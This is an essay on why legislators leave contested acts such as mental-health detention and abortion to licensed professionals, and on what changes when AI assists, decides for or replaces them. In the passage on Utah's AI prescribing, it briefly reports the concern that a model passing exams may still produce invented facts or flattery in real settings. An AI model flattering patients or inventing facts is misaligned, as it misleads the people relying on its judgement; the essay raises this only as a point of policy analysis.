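# Why legislators put contested decisions in the hands of licensed professionals, and what AI changes

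## What a licensed gatekeeper does

Professional gatekeeping is a legal rule that an act may go ahead only if a licensed professional approves or performs it. A licensed professional is someone, such as a doctor, lawyer or auditor, whom the law admits to an occupation and whom a board or court can discipline or expel. Legislators often apply the rule to contested acts, which the state permits, orders or relies on although many citizens consider them wrong or dangerous. Examples include abortion, assisted dying and executions. Software can now do much of the reading, checking and drafting behind a professional's approval, and in at least one place it has begun to give the approval itself. How much this matters depends on what the professional was there to provide.

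### Detention on two doctors' word

In England and Wales, a hospital can hold a person who has committed no crime and wants to leave. Section 2 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* allows detention for up to 28 days to assess a mental disorder, if two registered doctors support the application with written recommendations. Each doctor must state that, in their opinion, the person's disorder warrants detention for assessment, and that the person "ought to be so detained" for their own health or safety or to protect others. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26* recorded 56,461 new detentions in England under all sections of the Act that year. The true total is probably higher because some hospitals submitted incomplete data or none.

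The paperwork gives the hospital's managers "sufficient authority" under section 6 to detain the patient, which would otherwise be false imprisonment. If the application appears to be in order, the managers may act on it without further proof of any fact or opinion it contains, so the people who sign the forms make the judgement.

Shorter detentions require fewer signatures. A nurse who records the reasons in writing can hold an inpatient for six hours. An emergency admission of 72 hours needs one doctor's recommendation. Detention for treatment under section 3, which can last six months, requires recommendations from two doctors, who must also explain why no other way of dealing with the patient would do.

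An error discovered in 2012 showed how much the signatory's legal status matters, apart from skill. One of the two doctors must be approved under section 12 of the Act. In four of England's ten strategic health authorities (regional bodies of the NHS), officials had delegated the approval of these doctors to local mental health trusts, which had no power to approve them. UK Parliament's *Lords considers Mental Health (Approval Functions) Bill* (2012) reports that about 2,000 clinicians lacked a proper approval and had taken part in detaining between 4,000 and 5,000 of the patients then in hospital. The health minister Norman Lamb told the Commons that nobody had suggested any decision was clinically inappropriate, according to Hansard's *Tuesday 30th October 2012* (2012). The government's lawyers also saw good arguments that the detentions had been lawful.

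Ministers brought in an emergency bill anyway. The Commons took it up on 30 October and the Lords finished with it the next day. The *Mental Health (Approval Functions) Act 2012* treats anyone who had purported to give such an approval as having had the power to give it. The patients had already received whatever protection medical expertise could offer, and only the legal authority was in doubt. Parliament supplied that authority retroactively to people who might never have had it. Because a legislature confers this kind of authority, it could confer it on someone or something else.

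So far Parliament has kept the requirement that two doctors recommend detention, but the Mental Health Act 2025 narrows the grounds for it. Under the amended wording, set out in the barrister Ruck Keene's *Unofficial update to DHSC Keeling Schedule* (2025), the doctors will have to find that "serious harm may be caused" to the patient or someone else without detention, and weigh the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm. A few other sections of the Act took effect on 18 February 2026, but there is no timetable yet for the rest, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*.

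### What a licence involves

Under section 48 of the *Medical Act 1983*, a medical certificate required by any statute is valid only if the person who signs it is fully registered and holds a licence to practise. This rule applies regardless of how skilled the person is at diagnosis.

Licensing first controls who may enter a profession. American states have until now required years of education, supervised training, standardised tests and a formal licence before anyone may prescribe (Bressman, 2026, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*). This system developed in the late nineteenth century, in a market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910, a survey of North American medical schools, then pushed the states towards common standards. Licensing also keeps out competitors, and doctors' associations were aware of this when they lobbied for it.

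A licence brings duties to the client, such as loyalty, confidentiality and explaining enough for the client to give real consent. It also brings duties to the public that the client cannot waive. The *Annex* of extracts from the professional code of the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and licenses British doctors, includes an example. Doctors must take reasonable steps to check that the information they communicate professionally is accurate, and must not deliberately leave out anything relevant. Gatekeeping depends heavily on duties to the public, because the person who wants the signature is often the client, and may be paying for it.

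Malpractice suits and professional discipline enforce the duties. A patient can sue if a doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and caused harm, though an insurer or the health service usually pays. Discipline falls on the doctor personally, since insurance cannot restore a lost licence. A board can issue a reprimand, attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

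How real that threat is depends on who sits on the board. In most American states, working members of the profession judge their colleagues, mostly in response to complaints, and very few complaints against doctors end in public discipline. Britain had a similar arrangement until a series of scandals, the worst involving Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of his patients. A tribunal separate from the General Medical Council (GMC) now hears the cases, and lay people and lawyers sit on it alongside doctors.

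### Certifying, performing and vouching

Statutes give licensed gatekeepers three legal roles. The doctors in a section 2 case certify that the legal conditions for detention are met, and other people then carry it out. A doctor who ends a pregnancy or gives a lethal injection performs the act itself. Others vouch for someone else's statement, as when a lawyer signs a court filing based on what a client said, or an auditor gives an opinion on accounts that the company's managers prepared. One person can have more than one role. For example, the same doctor can certify that an abortion is lawful and then perform it.

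The effect of a refusal depends on the professional's role. If a doctor will not certify, the applicant can look for another who will, and the first refusal may leave little trace. If a professional refuses to perform an act, it remains undone until someone else with the skill agrees to do it. An auditor who declines to vouch warns investors and lenders who were relying on the auditor's name, and that warning can do damage even if another auditor signs later.

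These tasks also differ in how much of the work software can do. Certifying and vouching end in a document, which software can produce. But people believe the document partly because the signatory could lose a livelihood if it turns out to be false, and software can less easily provide that assurance.

### Accountability, moral filtering and the capacity to refuse

Expertise is a professional's most obvious contribution and the one software is most likely to match. Professional gatekeeping can also provide three others.

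Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain the decision, and that others can sue, discipline or punish that person for it. In the detention case, section 139 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* limits this liability. A doctor is liable in civil or criminal proceedings only for acting in bad faith or without reasonable care. A patient needs the High Court's permission to bring a civil claim, and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Wilfully making a false statement in a recommendation is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

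A careful doctor who makes an honest mistake therefore has little to fear from the courts. Section 139 does not protect NHS trusts, so the hospital is easier to sue than the doctor who signed. The section also doesn't mention professional discipline, so the doctor's registration is still at risk. People can be held accountable for dishonesty or carelessness, but not merely because a patient was detained for 28 days unnecessarily.

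Moral filtering means judging each case on grounds that the statute does not spell out, and stopping some cases that meet its wording. To test for it, one has to identify the lawful requests that a professional stopped, which is difficult. *A prospective, quantitative study of mental health act assessments in England* (Singh, Paul and colleagues, 2017) followed 4,423 assessments in Birmingham, Oxford and London, over four months of each year from 2008 to 2011. Of those with a known outcome, 33.8% ended without detention, but the figures do not isolate the cases that met the legal criteria and were stopped on moral grounds. Some patients will have fallen short of the criteria, and others accepted help without compulsion: 319 assessments ended in voluntary admission and 442 in voluntary treatment outside hospital.

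The same study offers better evidence, because the law changed shortly after its first round of data collection. In November 2008, amendments to the Act widened the definition of mental disorder and abolished the "treatability test", which had often kept people with personality disorders out of compulsory care. The government wanted such patients to be easier to detain. Yet the share of all assessments that ended in detention changed little, from 65.6% in 2008 to 71.3%, 64.7% and 63.5% in the next three years. Among people with personality disorders, it rose from 23 of 57 to 125 of 251, but that rise could be due to chance. Perhaps the assessors kept to their own threshold after Parliament lowered the legal one, but this is a guess, because the "before" group included only 57 people with personality disorders and services were changing at the same time.

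The word "ought" in Section 2 of the Mental Health Act leaves each doctor to decide how much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty, so a doctor who seems to be refusing on moral grounds may simply be applying the statute. This discretion also makes it hard for patients to know why outcomes differ. In London, 26.2% of assessments ended without detention, compared with 40.9% in Oxford, and a patient has no way of knowing whether the patients or the assessors differed.

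The capacity to refuse is the legal and practical ability to decline to take part, with consequences a person can bear. The test here is who has refused in the past, and what then happened to them and to the act. The law or the profession protects some refusals on moral grounds, which are called conscientious objection. Professionals who refuse without that protection may lose their jobs. In a detention case, a doctor can withhold the recommendation without penalty under section 2, but the section doesn't stop the applicant from asking another doctor. One refusal delays the act and gets it a second look, but stopping a practice altogether takes many refusals, or one from somebody the state cannot replace.

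A professional can also raise a doubt without refusing anything. According to Hansard, the faulty approvals of 2012 came to light because a single doctor queried an approval panel's processes. The case shows why it helps to have people in the system who can ask awkward questions, but also why it is risky to rely on them, since in some places the arrangement had been running for ten years.

### Three uses of AI

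In its most modest role, AI assists a professional who still decides. A program might summarise a patient's records or flag a history of self-harm before the doctor examines the patient and reaches a view. Regulators treat this much like the use of any other tool. The GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and expects developers, employers or doctors who helped to create, test or update a tool to remain responsible for that work (*Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*). The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* likewise leaves doctors answerable for all their clinical decisions. Regulators have had few occasions to apply such rules. Patient Safety Learning (2026) counted six complaints to the GMC about AI, concerning five doctors, in the first half of 2026. Two of the complaints from 2025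 had led to investigations.

In a second arrangement, AI decides and a professional signs off, which means formally approving work done by other people or software. The paperwork looks exactly like that of an assisted decision, but the two differ in whether the professional would have caught a wrong answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt, makes that less likely, and a heavy caseload reduces the chance further. At the extreme, professionals rubber-stamp decisions, signing off without really examining the case. They did this long before computers, but it is easier to justify when the software is usually right.

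Section 2 requires the doctor to state an opinion. A doctor who signs a program's conclusion without forming one has stated something untrue, even if the software is accurate and whether or not the patient needed to be in hospital. The doctor can still be punished and can still legally refuse to sign, but no longer judges the individual case. The quickest way to detect this loss is to ask how long the professional spends on each file and how often they overrule the machine.

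The third use is replacement, in which software makes the decision without a professional approving it first. English law rules this out for detention, since the recommendations must come from registered medical practitioners, but a legislature or regulator can lift such a requirement, as Utah has done for some prescription renewals. Bressman, who criticises the Utah scheme, would rather license AI systems, testing their competence before they enter practice and monitoring them continuously afterwards. He argues that generative AI works more like a clinician than a medical device, and that passing a board-style exam is no longer enough, because a model that does well on test questions may still produce invented facts or flattery in real settings.

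Such a licence would address competence, and a regulator could withdraw it. It would do less for the other functions. Losing a licence ends a doctor's career, but when software loses one, the loss falls on the company that sells it, so any deterrent has to work through that company. Moral filtering would depend on what the developer had built in. It might well be more consistent than the assessments in London and Oxford, but a mistaken threshold would apply to every patient at once. The system could refuse only where its developer and operator had allowed it to.

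## Why legislators give contested decisions to professionals

When legislators permit a contested act, they could list the permitted cases in the statute, or send each case to a court or a government agency. Often they leave the decision to a profession instead. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have suggested several reasons, some of which reflect better on legislators than others. Most of these writers were writing about federal agencies, markets or company fraud, so their theories need slight adjustment to cover abortion or assisted dying. More than one theory can be true of the same law, since its supporters may have voted for it for different reasons. The theories differ on when legislators will be willing to delegate a decision and when they will want it back.

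### Knowledge that a statute cannot contain

Doctors know things that legislators do not, and no statute can anticipate every patient. The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) is the classic account of why people rely on doctors. Patients know far less than the doctor, cannot try out an operation before buying it, and often cannot tell afterwards whether it helped. Ordinary competition works badly in these conditions, so societies fall back on licensing and on a professional ethic that puts the patient's welfare ahead of the doctor's profit. Arrow noticed that people also trust doctors to certify illness and injury for legal purposes, expecting them to care more about getting it right than about pleasing the customer, and legislators need the same from anyone they ask to approve a contested act.

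While Arrow was explaining why patients trust doctors, the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran asked when Congress trusts federal agencies, in *Delegating Powers* (1999). They compared Congress to a manufacturer deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write a detailed law itself, which takes time and information, or leave the details to an agency, which may do something Congress dislikes. They measured how much discretion more than 250 major postwar laws gave the executive branch, and found that Congress delegated more on technically complex subjects and less when the president belonged to the other party.

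Congress can't appoint the nation's doctors or cut their budget, so the finding applies to doctors only loosely. If it does apply, we would expect legislators to delegate to doctors whose values they expect to share, and to stop when they see the profession as an opponent, no matter how much its members know.

Expertise also covers only part of what professionals must decide under contested laws. A doctor can estimate how dangerous a pregnancy is, but medical training does not settle how much danger justifies ending it. When a law has doctors answer both questions on one form, they give a moral opinion along with a medical one.

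### Someone else to blame

In a 1982 article on how legislators choose between forms of regulation, the political scientist Morris Fiorina proposed a less flattering motive, avoiding blame. If an agency makes the decision, voters give the legislator less credit for good results and less blame for bad ones. Delegating therefore helps the legislator when it removes more blame than credit. Suppose a law would win a legislator ten votes and lose fourteen. If handing the decision to someone else halves both numbers, the net loss falls from four votes to two.

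Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in 1986 that the calculation often comes out this way because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore spend much of their effort avoiding blame, even when they could have claimed credit. They keep awkward subjects off the agenda, blame someone else, hand the decision to others, or join the winning side once it is clear which side that is. The theory fits contested acts well, since a large group will feel it has lost whichever way the vote goes.

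In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested in a laboratory whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. One player in a group of four could divide some money equally, favour herself and a partner at the expense of the other two, or leave the choice to the partner. The players who stood to lose could then pay to punish. When the partner made the selfish choice, these players mostly punished the partner. Players who had delegated were punished much less than players who had made the selfish choice themselves.

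It is less clear whether real voters punish politicians as the theory assumes. Political scientists had long treated cuts to welfare benefits as electorally dangerous, but *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) cites newer findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for them. Politicians may worry too much about punishment, or they may escape it because they are good at passing the blame. Neither the laboratory research nor the welfare research involved handing a moral decision to doctors, so blame avoidance remains a plausible but undemonstrated motive for doing so.

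### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue that when a life-saving treatment is scarce, any published rule for allocating it implies that some people's lives matter less. According to a 1978 Kirkus review, the book considers markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom, and finds all of them untenable. Societies therefore adopt a method, come to resent it for the values it offends, reform it, and later turn against the reform, in a repeating cycle.

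A body that decides cases without giving general reasons can soften the conflict. Calabresi and Bobbitt called such a body "aresponsible", and their model was the jury. Jurors return a verdict and disband, and nobody can hold them to a principle in the next case. Many juries have awarded damages to accident victims who were partly at fault, even though the old rule that such victims get nothing was still law.

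Doctors work in a somewhat similar way. They usually have to record reasons, but only about one patient at a time, and nobody requires them to explain how that patient differs from the last. If this theory is right, we should expect legislators to prefer professionals where any explicit rule would offend people, and to take little interest in collecting statistics on how the professionals decide.

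Kidney dialysis shows how leaving a contested choice to doctors can conceal it. When the treatment was new, doctors in Seattle had more suitable patients than places, and asked an anonymous committee of unpaid local people, which became known as the "God Committee", to choose among them. In Britain, doctors made the choice as part of clinical practice, where it was less visible. *Life and Death in a Welfare State*, an article on British kidney patients, reports that hospital-based treatment was more common than treatment elsewhere by two to one in France, three to one in West Germany and almost four to one in Italy, while most British patients were treated outside hospital.

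Home dialysis is better for many patients, but the article attributes its dominance in Britain mainly to years of underfunding. It quotes an American analyst who called home dialysis a way of rationing, because only the fittest of these very ill patients do well at home. A doctor who judged someone unsuitable for it was making a clinical decision that also, perhaps unintentionally, helped keep treatment within the budget.

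Calabresi has defended this kind of indirectness. In a later passage on injury lawsuits, quoted by the Cato Institute, he wrote that courts are to some extent "pricing lives and safety", but without the moral harm of doing so openly. A price list for limbs would offend people, and they accept the expense of litigation partly to avoid having one.

Critics object that this kind of delegation disguises a political choice as a technical one, so citizens can't see the rule to vote against it. In the legal version of this objection, set out in a FindLaw reference article, professional bodies that make rules for their own members hold power without answering to the public through the usual constitutional channels. The problem grows when their rules affect outsiders, and again when one body writes the rules, interprets them and punishes violations.

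Defenders can reply that legislators may take the decision back at any time, and that an open rule would still have to treat different patients the same way. The first reply depends on how much legislators know. British voters could hardly object to dialysis rationing while it looked like a preference for treating people at home.

### A bargain both sides can accept

Professional discretion also helps legislators pass a law when they disagree. Those who want a practice to be rare expect doctors to refuse requests, while those who want it to be available expect doctors to approve them. Both sides could hold these expectations under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, which required two doctors' opinions. This suggests that such laws will use vague wording, and that the bargain will last only while neither side can win outright.

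Participants rarely confirm that this was the motive, but one did for Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. The 1965 legislation opens by forbidding federal officials to exercise "any supervision or control over the practice of medicine". Wilbur Cohen, one of the programme's chief architects, later explained that its sponsors added this to answer opponents who said federal officials would interfere in diagnosis and treatment (Shachar, Baruch and King, 2026, *Encroachment on the Medical Profession*).

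The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation, fought the bill anyway. Once it passed, doctors benefited financially. Medicare paid "reasonable" or "customary" fees, which in practice depended on what doctors charged, and costs climbed through the 1970s. The clause reassured nervous voters and suited a powerful lobby, so Cohen's account is about as consistent with a bargain between political opponents as with a concession to the profession.

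### Enforcement through someone with a name to lose

Police and inspectors cannot watch every transaction. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but could prevent it. He called this gatekeeper liability. It falls on private parties who can stop a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant or lawyer whose client is committing fraud. A company's managers may think a fraud is worth the risk, but the auditor earns a fee either way and stands to lose its reputation with its other clients as well.

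Kraakman thought the strategy worked only if ordinary penalties failed to deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper needed some legal pressure to act. The gatekeeper also had to be able to spot misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer had to have no easy way around the gatekeeper. This last condition is hard to meet when an applicant can ask another doctor.

Gilson (1990) raised the same difficulty about lawyers who might screen out lawsuits brought only to harass an opponent. He asked whether lawyers would want the job and whether clients would let them do it. Lawyers can refuse when clients depend on their judgement, but large companies had begun to hire their own lawyers, who could assess outside firms and replace an uncooperative one. Gatekeepers therefore lose their power to refuse as their clients become better informed.

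Legislators who think this way want an identifiable person who will check the paperwork because carelessness could end their career. The professional's conscience doesn't matter to them. We should expect these legislators to attach penalties to the signature and to favour small, licensed professions whose members are easy to find.

### What the profession gains

Legislators may also delegate because professionals ask them to. In 1904 the AMA set up a council to grade medical schools, and in 1906 it fully approved only half of the 160 that existed. State licensing boards adopted its stricter requirements. After the Flexner Report backed these requirements in 1910, more than half the schools closed or merged, including five of the seven founded to train Black doctors. With fewer graduates, doctors already in practice faced less competition, and poor and rural areas had too few doctors.

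Doctors then resisted letting other professions do their work. State laws limit what nurse practitioners may diagnose or prescribe without a doctor's supervision, and the AMA still opposes relaxing those limits, although growing evidence suggests that doing so improves access to care without making it worse. A critic would say that whenever the law requires a doctor's signature, it guarantees a doctor a fee. American states have also used their licensing laws more against practitioners of alternative medicine than against bad doctors.

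Shachar and colleagues accept that professional standards shut out women and people of colour, but argue that rigorous training has made care better. One study they cite used national Medicare claims to compare surgeons' complication rates for eight planned operations. Surgeons with board certification, a specialist qualification beyond the basic licence, were less likely to have unusually high or low rates. Keeping up the certificate through later study and tests made no difference. Better surgeons may be more likely to seek certification, so the study only modestly supports the entry requirements and doesn't support the continuing ones.

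The lobbying theory best explains why doctors, rather than nurses or pharmacists, control so much routine care. It explains their control of contested acts less well, because these acts often bring a doctor little money and a good deal of trouble. A profession seeking income would gladly let others sign off on some of them.

### When legislators take decisions back

In recent years American politicians and judges have instead taken some medical decisions away from doctors and patients. Shachar and colleagues, two lawyers and a gynaecologist with a law degree, call it encroachment when the state replaces an evidence-based medical judgement with a political or legal one. They openly criticise this trend and chose their examples to support that criticism. Most medical decisions remain with doctors and patients.

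They trace the change through the Supreme Court. In 2000 it struck down a Nebraska ban on a method of late abortion, and two justices doubted that a state could have any legitimate interest in making a doctor use a less safe method. Congress passed a similar ban in 2003, with up to two years in prison for doctors who broke it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists told the Court the method was safe and sometimes the best available. In 2007 the Court upheld the ban, reasoning that legislatures have wide discretion where medical opinion is uncertain.

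In 2022 the Supreme Court returned the regulation of abortion to the states in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Three years later, in *United States v. Skrmetti*, it upheld a Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors but allows them for minors with other conditions. Justice Clarence Thomas welcomed the result because it left a disputed question to elected representatives and did not defer to medical organisations.

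Shachar and colleagues reply that uncertainty is normal in medicine, and that a ban prevents the research that would reduce it. They also doubt that politicians will revise a law as evidence changes. They accept state action that protects health and safety, such as licensing hospitals or requiring vaccines, but object when the state overrides what doctors and patients would choose together. That objection applies to bills to ban or restrict mRNA vaccines, which appeared in at least seven state legislatures in 2025 and passed in none.

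This distinction works well enough for vaccines, where the argument is about safety, but less well for abortion, where many opponents accept the medical facts and object on moral grounds. Doctors have no special authority over the moral status of a fetus, so their consensus can't show that a legislature has overstepped. They also can't count on public support. In a survey covering all fifty states, trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

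When legislators take a decision back from professionals, they usually leave part of it with them. The Texas abortion ban makes an exception for a life-threatening condition that puts the woman at risk of death or of "substantial impairment of a major bodily function", and it leaves a doctor to decide who qualifies. Twenty women whom doctors had refused abortions, despite severe complications or fatal fetal abnormalities, and two obstetricians asked the courts to protect any doctor who acted in good faith. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court kept the stricter test of "reasonable medical judgment", which allows a prosecutor to call other doctors to testify that the first one was wrong.

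The same court had said in an earlier case that judges should stay out of medical decisions, and suggested that the state medical board issue guidance. The board did so, but several doctors said the guidance didn't help. In a 2023 survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists, 55% of those in states with bans felt less able to practise to the accepted standard of care, compared with 36% nationally.

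Doctors in a Georgia case had even less guidance. Adriana Smith was nine weeks pregnant when doctors declared her brain-dead. Her family said the hospital believed the state's abortion law required it to keep her on life support until the fetus could survive outside the womb. The attorney general's office said that withdrawing life support would not count as an abortion, but a state senator who had written the law said the hospital was right to continue.

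### Which explanations survive

These cases are an imperfect test, because until 2022 the Constitution, as the Supreme Court read it, kept states from banning most abortions. Many legislators were taking back a decision they had never agreed to give away. With that caveat, expertise alone explains the cases poorly, since doctors knew no less about late abortion in 2007 than in 2000. It does explain the exceptions for emergencies, because no legislature can list every emergency. Epstein and O'Halloran's condition explains the cases better, because legislators withdrew discretion from a profession whose leading organisations had publicly opposed them.

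The evidence also fits the compromise theory, which predicts that a bargain struck because neither side could win will end when one side can. Calabresi and Bobbitt expected societies to turn against each method eventually, and that happened here, although it is hard to see what evidence would count against a theory of permanent dissatisfaction. The lobbying theory fits poorly, because the doctors' organisations fought these changes and mostly lost.

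Weaver's theory still applies in an altered form. Where most of a legislator's supporters want an abortion ban, voting for it brings credit, and joining the bandwagon was one of the strategies Weaver described. The ban's exceptions still shift blame to doctors. If a Texas doctor waits too long and a patient dies, the legislator can say that the law allowed the abortion.

Kraakman's theory best explains these bans. They threaten doctors, who are easy to find and have a licence and a career to lose, and this is far cheaper than policing everyone who might want the treatment. Legislators still use doctors as gatekeepers but have taken away much of their discretion.

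### If software could do the task

A legislator who delegates for the sake of expertise should accept software once it judges real cases better than doctors do. If she also distrusts doctors' values, she may like software because she can dictate a threshold to one supplier more easily than to thousands of practitioners. A legislature at odds with the medical profession could therefore use software to bypass doctors.

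A legislator who wants to avoid blame faces a harder choice between software and a doctor. Weaver's next book, *Automatic Government* (1988), was about indexation, which raises benefits with prices by formula so that nobody has to vote on them. Legislators can shift blame to a machine in much the same way, but somebody in government chose the machine, and reporters can find out who. A doctor makes a better scapegoat. The safest course politically is to let software decide and keep a doctor's name on the form, and it hardly matters for this purpose whether the doctor has read the file.

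Software makes a tragic choice harder to hide. A researcher can submit the same case twice, changing only the age or address, and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a jury. People who want to spare the public an explicit rule would have reason to oppose such a system or keep it secret, while critics of hidden rationing would have reason to want it made public. Compromise would also be harder, because two parties that can both accept "a doctor's opinion" would have to agree on how the system should treat borderline cases before anyone used it.

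Gatekeeper enforcement could work on a software company if the penalties were large enough to matter to it. The company would also face the pressure Gilson saw on lawyers, because hospitals and insurers can switch to a supplier whose system refuses less often. Doctors' associations have a strong incentive to argue that a doctor must sign whatever the software decides. That requirement would protect patients if the doctor examined the case, but it would preserve doctors' fees even if the doctor didn't.

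## Abortion in Britain: two doctors must sign

Abortion is still a crime in Britain, with exceptions set by Parliament. Under the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861*, anyone in England or Wales who unlawfully procures a woman's miscarriage can go to prison for life. Until April 2026 that included the woman herself. The *Infant Life (Preservation) Act 1929* also makes it an offence to deliberately kill, before or during birth, a fetus developed enough to be born alive. In Scotland abortion is a crime at common law. The *Abortion Act 1967* left these offences in place but protects a doctor who ends a pregnancy on certain grounds. Except in emergencies, two doctors must think that one of those grounds applies.

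### What the doctors certify

Section 1 of the Act sets out four grounds for abortion. The first applies up to the end of the 24th week, if continuing the pregnancy would put the physical or mental health of the woman or her existing children at greater risk than ending it. The other three have no time limit. They apply if an abortion is needed to prevent grave permanent injury to the woman's health, if the pregnancy threatens her life more than an abortion would, or if there is a substantial risk that the child would be "seriously handicapped". In assessing the risk to a woman's health, doctors may consider her "actual or reasonably foreseeable environment", which can include her housing, money and family.

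Both doctors must hold their opinion "in good faith". According to the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body and trade union, this means only that the doctor was neither dishonest nor negligent. The BMA's *The law and ethics of abortion* (2020) adds that courts have generally accepted that doctors acted in good faith if they followed accepted medical practice. A prosecutor has to prove that the doctor did not act in good faith, which is difficult but possible. In 1973 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a doctor who had made almost no enquiry into his patient's health.

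Both doctors must record their opinions on a form called HSA1, agree on at least one ground, and sign and date the form before the abortion. Neither has to meet the woman, and they can state on the form that they have not. One of them may also perform the abortion. Afterwards, the doctor who performed it must send the chief medical officer another form naming both certifying doctors. Failing to do so is a crime. The government should therefore have a record of who approved each abortion and on what ground. Officials check every notification, according to the Department of Health's *Guidance in Relation to Requirements of the Abortion Act 1967* (2014).

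### Why Parliament chose doctors

Doctors performed some abortions before 1967. In 1938 the surgeon Aleck Bourne ended the pregnancy of a 14-year-old girl whom soldiers had raped, and invited the authorities to prosecute him. The judge told the jury that preserving a woman's life could include preventing her from becoming "a physical or mental wreck", and the jury acquitted Bourne. After that, a woman with money could often find a psychiatrist and a surgeon willing to rely on the ruling. Many other women went to illegal abortionists. No doctor could be sure exactly which abortions were legal.

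David Steel, a Liberal MP, introduced a bill in 1966. His early version came closer than the final Act to a list of permitted reasons. Besides health and fetal abnormality, it had separate grounds for rape victims, for girls under 16 and for women whose capacity as mothers would be severely overstrained by another child. The BMA and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists objected. They did not want doctors to have to decide whether a rape had happened, or to face patients who claimed they were entitled to an abortion. They preferred a broad health ground that left doctors free to weigh a woman's circumstances. Steel dropped the separate grounds, and the Act's phrase about a woman's "environment" closely follows what the two bodies had proposed. The two bodies also wanted a consultant, a senior hospital specialist, to take charge of each abortion, but Parliament refused.

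Few MPs wanted to leave the decision to the woman. Steel assured the Commons that the bill's sponsors did not intend to allow abortion on request, and the requirement that two doctors sign made that assurance believable to colleagues who might otherwise have voted against the bill.

Historians differ in emphasis. John Keown's *Abortion, Doctors and the Law* (1988) stresses how well the medical profession protected its own discretion. Sally Sheldon's *Beyond Control* (1997) examines how MPs spoke about women seeking abortions, often describing them as desperate or irresponsible people whom a sensible doctor would steady and perhaps dissuade. On her account, Parliament moved some of the control over women from the criminal law to doctors. Drew Halfmann's *Doctors and Demonstrators* (2011) compares Britain with the United States and Canada and adds a party-political reason. British parties distanced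 themselves from abortion by allowing free votes, and treating it as a medical matter helped them do so.

These accounts are compatible, and all of them suggest a bargain between opponents more than a simple search for expertise. The medical bodies had asked not to rule on social questions separately. Parliament let doctors consider those questions when judging a woman's health, and nobody outside the consulting room would see how much weight doctors gave them.

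### One ground covers almost every case

The main ground compares the risk of continuing a pregnancy with the risk of ending it. Peers added this comparison when the bill reached the House of Lords, and it has mattered more than anything else in the Act. Early abortion is safer than carrying a pregnancy to term, so the comparison favours abortion for almost any woman who asks early enough. The BMA accepts that in the first trimester, roughly the first twelve weeks, "there will always be medical grounds" for an abortion.

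The official figures are what one would expect from such a test. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Abortion statistics commentary, England and Wales* (2026) reports 277,970 abortions for residents in 2023, the most since the Act came into force. It identifies each ground by its letter on the doctors' forms, which split the statute's first ground into C, for the woman's health, and D, for the health of her existing children.

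| Ground certified | Abortions in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A: greater risk to the woman's life (alone or with B, C or D) | 95 |
| B: to prevent grave permanent injury (alone or with C or D) | 75 |
| C: greater risk to the woman's health, up to 24 weeks (alone) | 273,700 |
| D: greater risk to her existing children's health, up to 24 weeks (alone or with C) | 1,020 |
| E: substantial risk of serious handicap (alone or with A to D) | 3,075 |
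| F or G: emergency, one doctor only | 5 |

Ground C accounts for 98% of abortions. Critics of the Act take this as proof that Britain in effect has abortion on request, and for early pregnancy they are close to right, because a doctor applying the statute could refuse only if he or she believed that this particular woman would be safer having the baby. The figures don't show how often doctors turn women away, because they count only abortions that took place.

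Doctors have much more to decide later in pregnancy. The Act does not define "seriously handicapped", so the BMA suggests they consider whether treatment could work, whether the child could become self-aware and communicate, and how much it would suffer. It also reports concern that doctors, afraid of prosecution if somebody challenges a late abortion, sometimes encourage women to decide before 24 weeks. Some conditions are not evident until after 20 weeks. The two-doctor requirement probably affects these few decisions far more than the other 98%, though not always for the better.

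### Forms signed in advance

In January 2012 inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, found that a doctor at a private clinic had been signing HSA1 forms before knowing which patients they were for. A colleague who had these forms could approve an abortion alone. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, asked the CQC to find out how common this was. That March, inspectors made unannounced visits to every abortion provider in less than two weeks.

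Inspectors found clear evidence of pre-signing at 14 of the 249 locations on which CQC (2012) published reports, or just under 6%. All 14 were NHS hospitals and clinics. Careless paperwork was more common. Lansley (2012) told Parliament that inspectors had seized evidence from around a fifth of providers, where forms were inconsistent or incomplete.

In an example from the Department of Health, a clinic received a woman's referral on 20 December and assessed her on 22 December, when one doctor saw her and signed. The other doctor's signature was dated 19 December, the day before the referral. Some places photocopied signatures. The Daily Mail reported that one doctor had left behind so many signed blank forms that a clinic was still using them four years later.

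Inspectors linked 67 doctors to pre-signing abortion forms. *GMC admits pre-signing abortion forms is illegal* (Macintyre, 2014) reported that the head of the GMC had called the practice illegal and that eleven MPs had asked the Metropolitan Police to investigate. But the Crown Prosecution Service had decided that prosecuting was not in the public interest, and none of the 67 went before a fitness-to-practise hearing. In *Doctors must not pre sign abortion forms*, a letter to the Catholic weekly *The Tablet*, the GMC's chief executive, Niall Dickson, denied that the council had done nothing. He said it had obtained a promise from every doctor to stop and had warned of "severe consequences" for anyone who continued.

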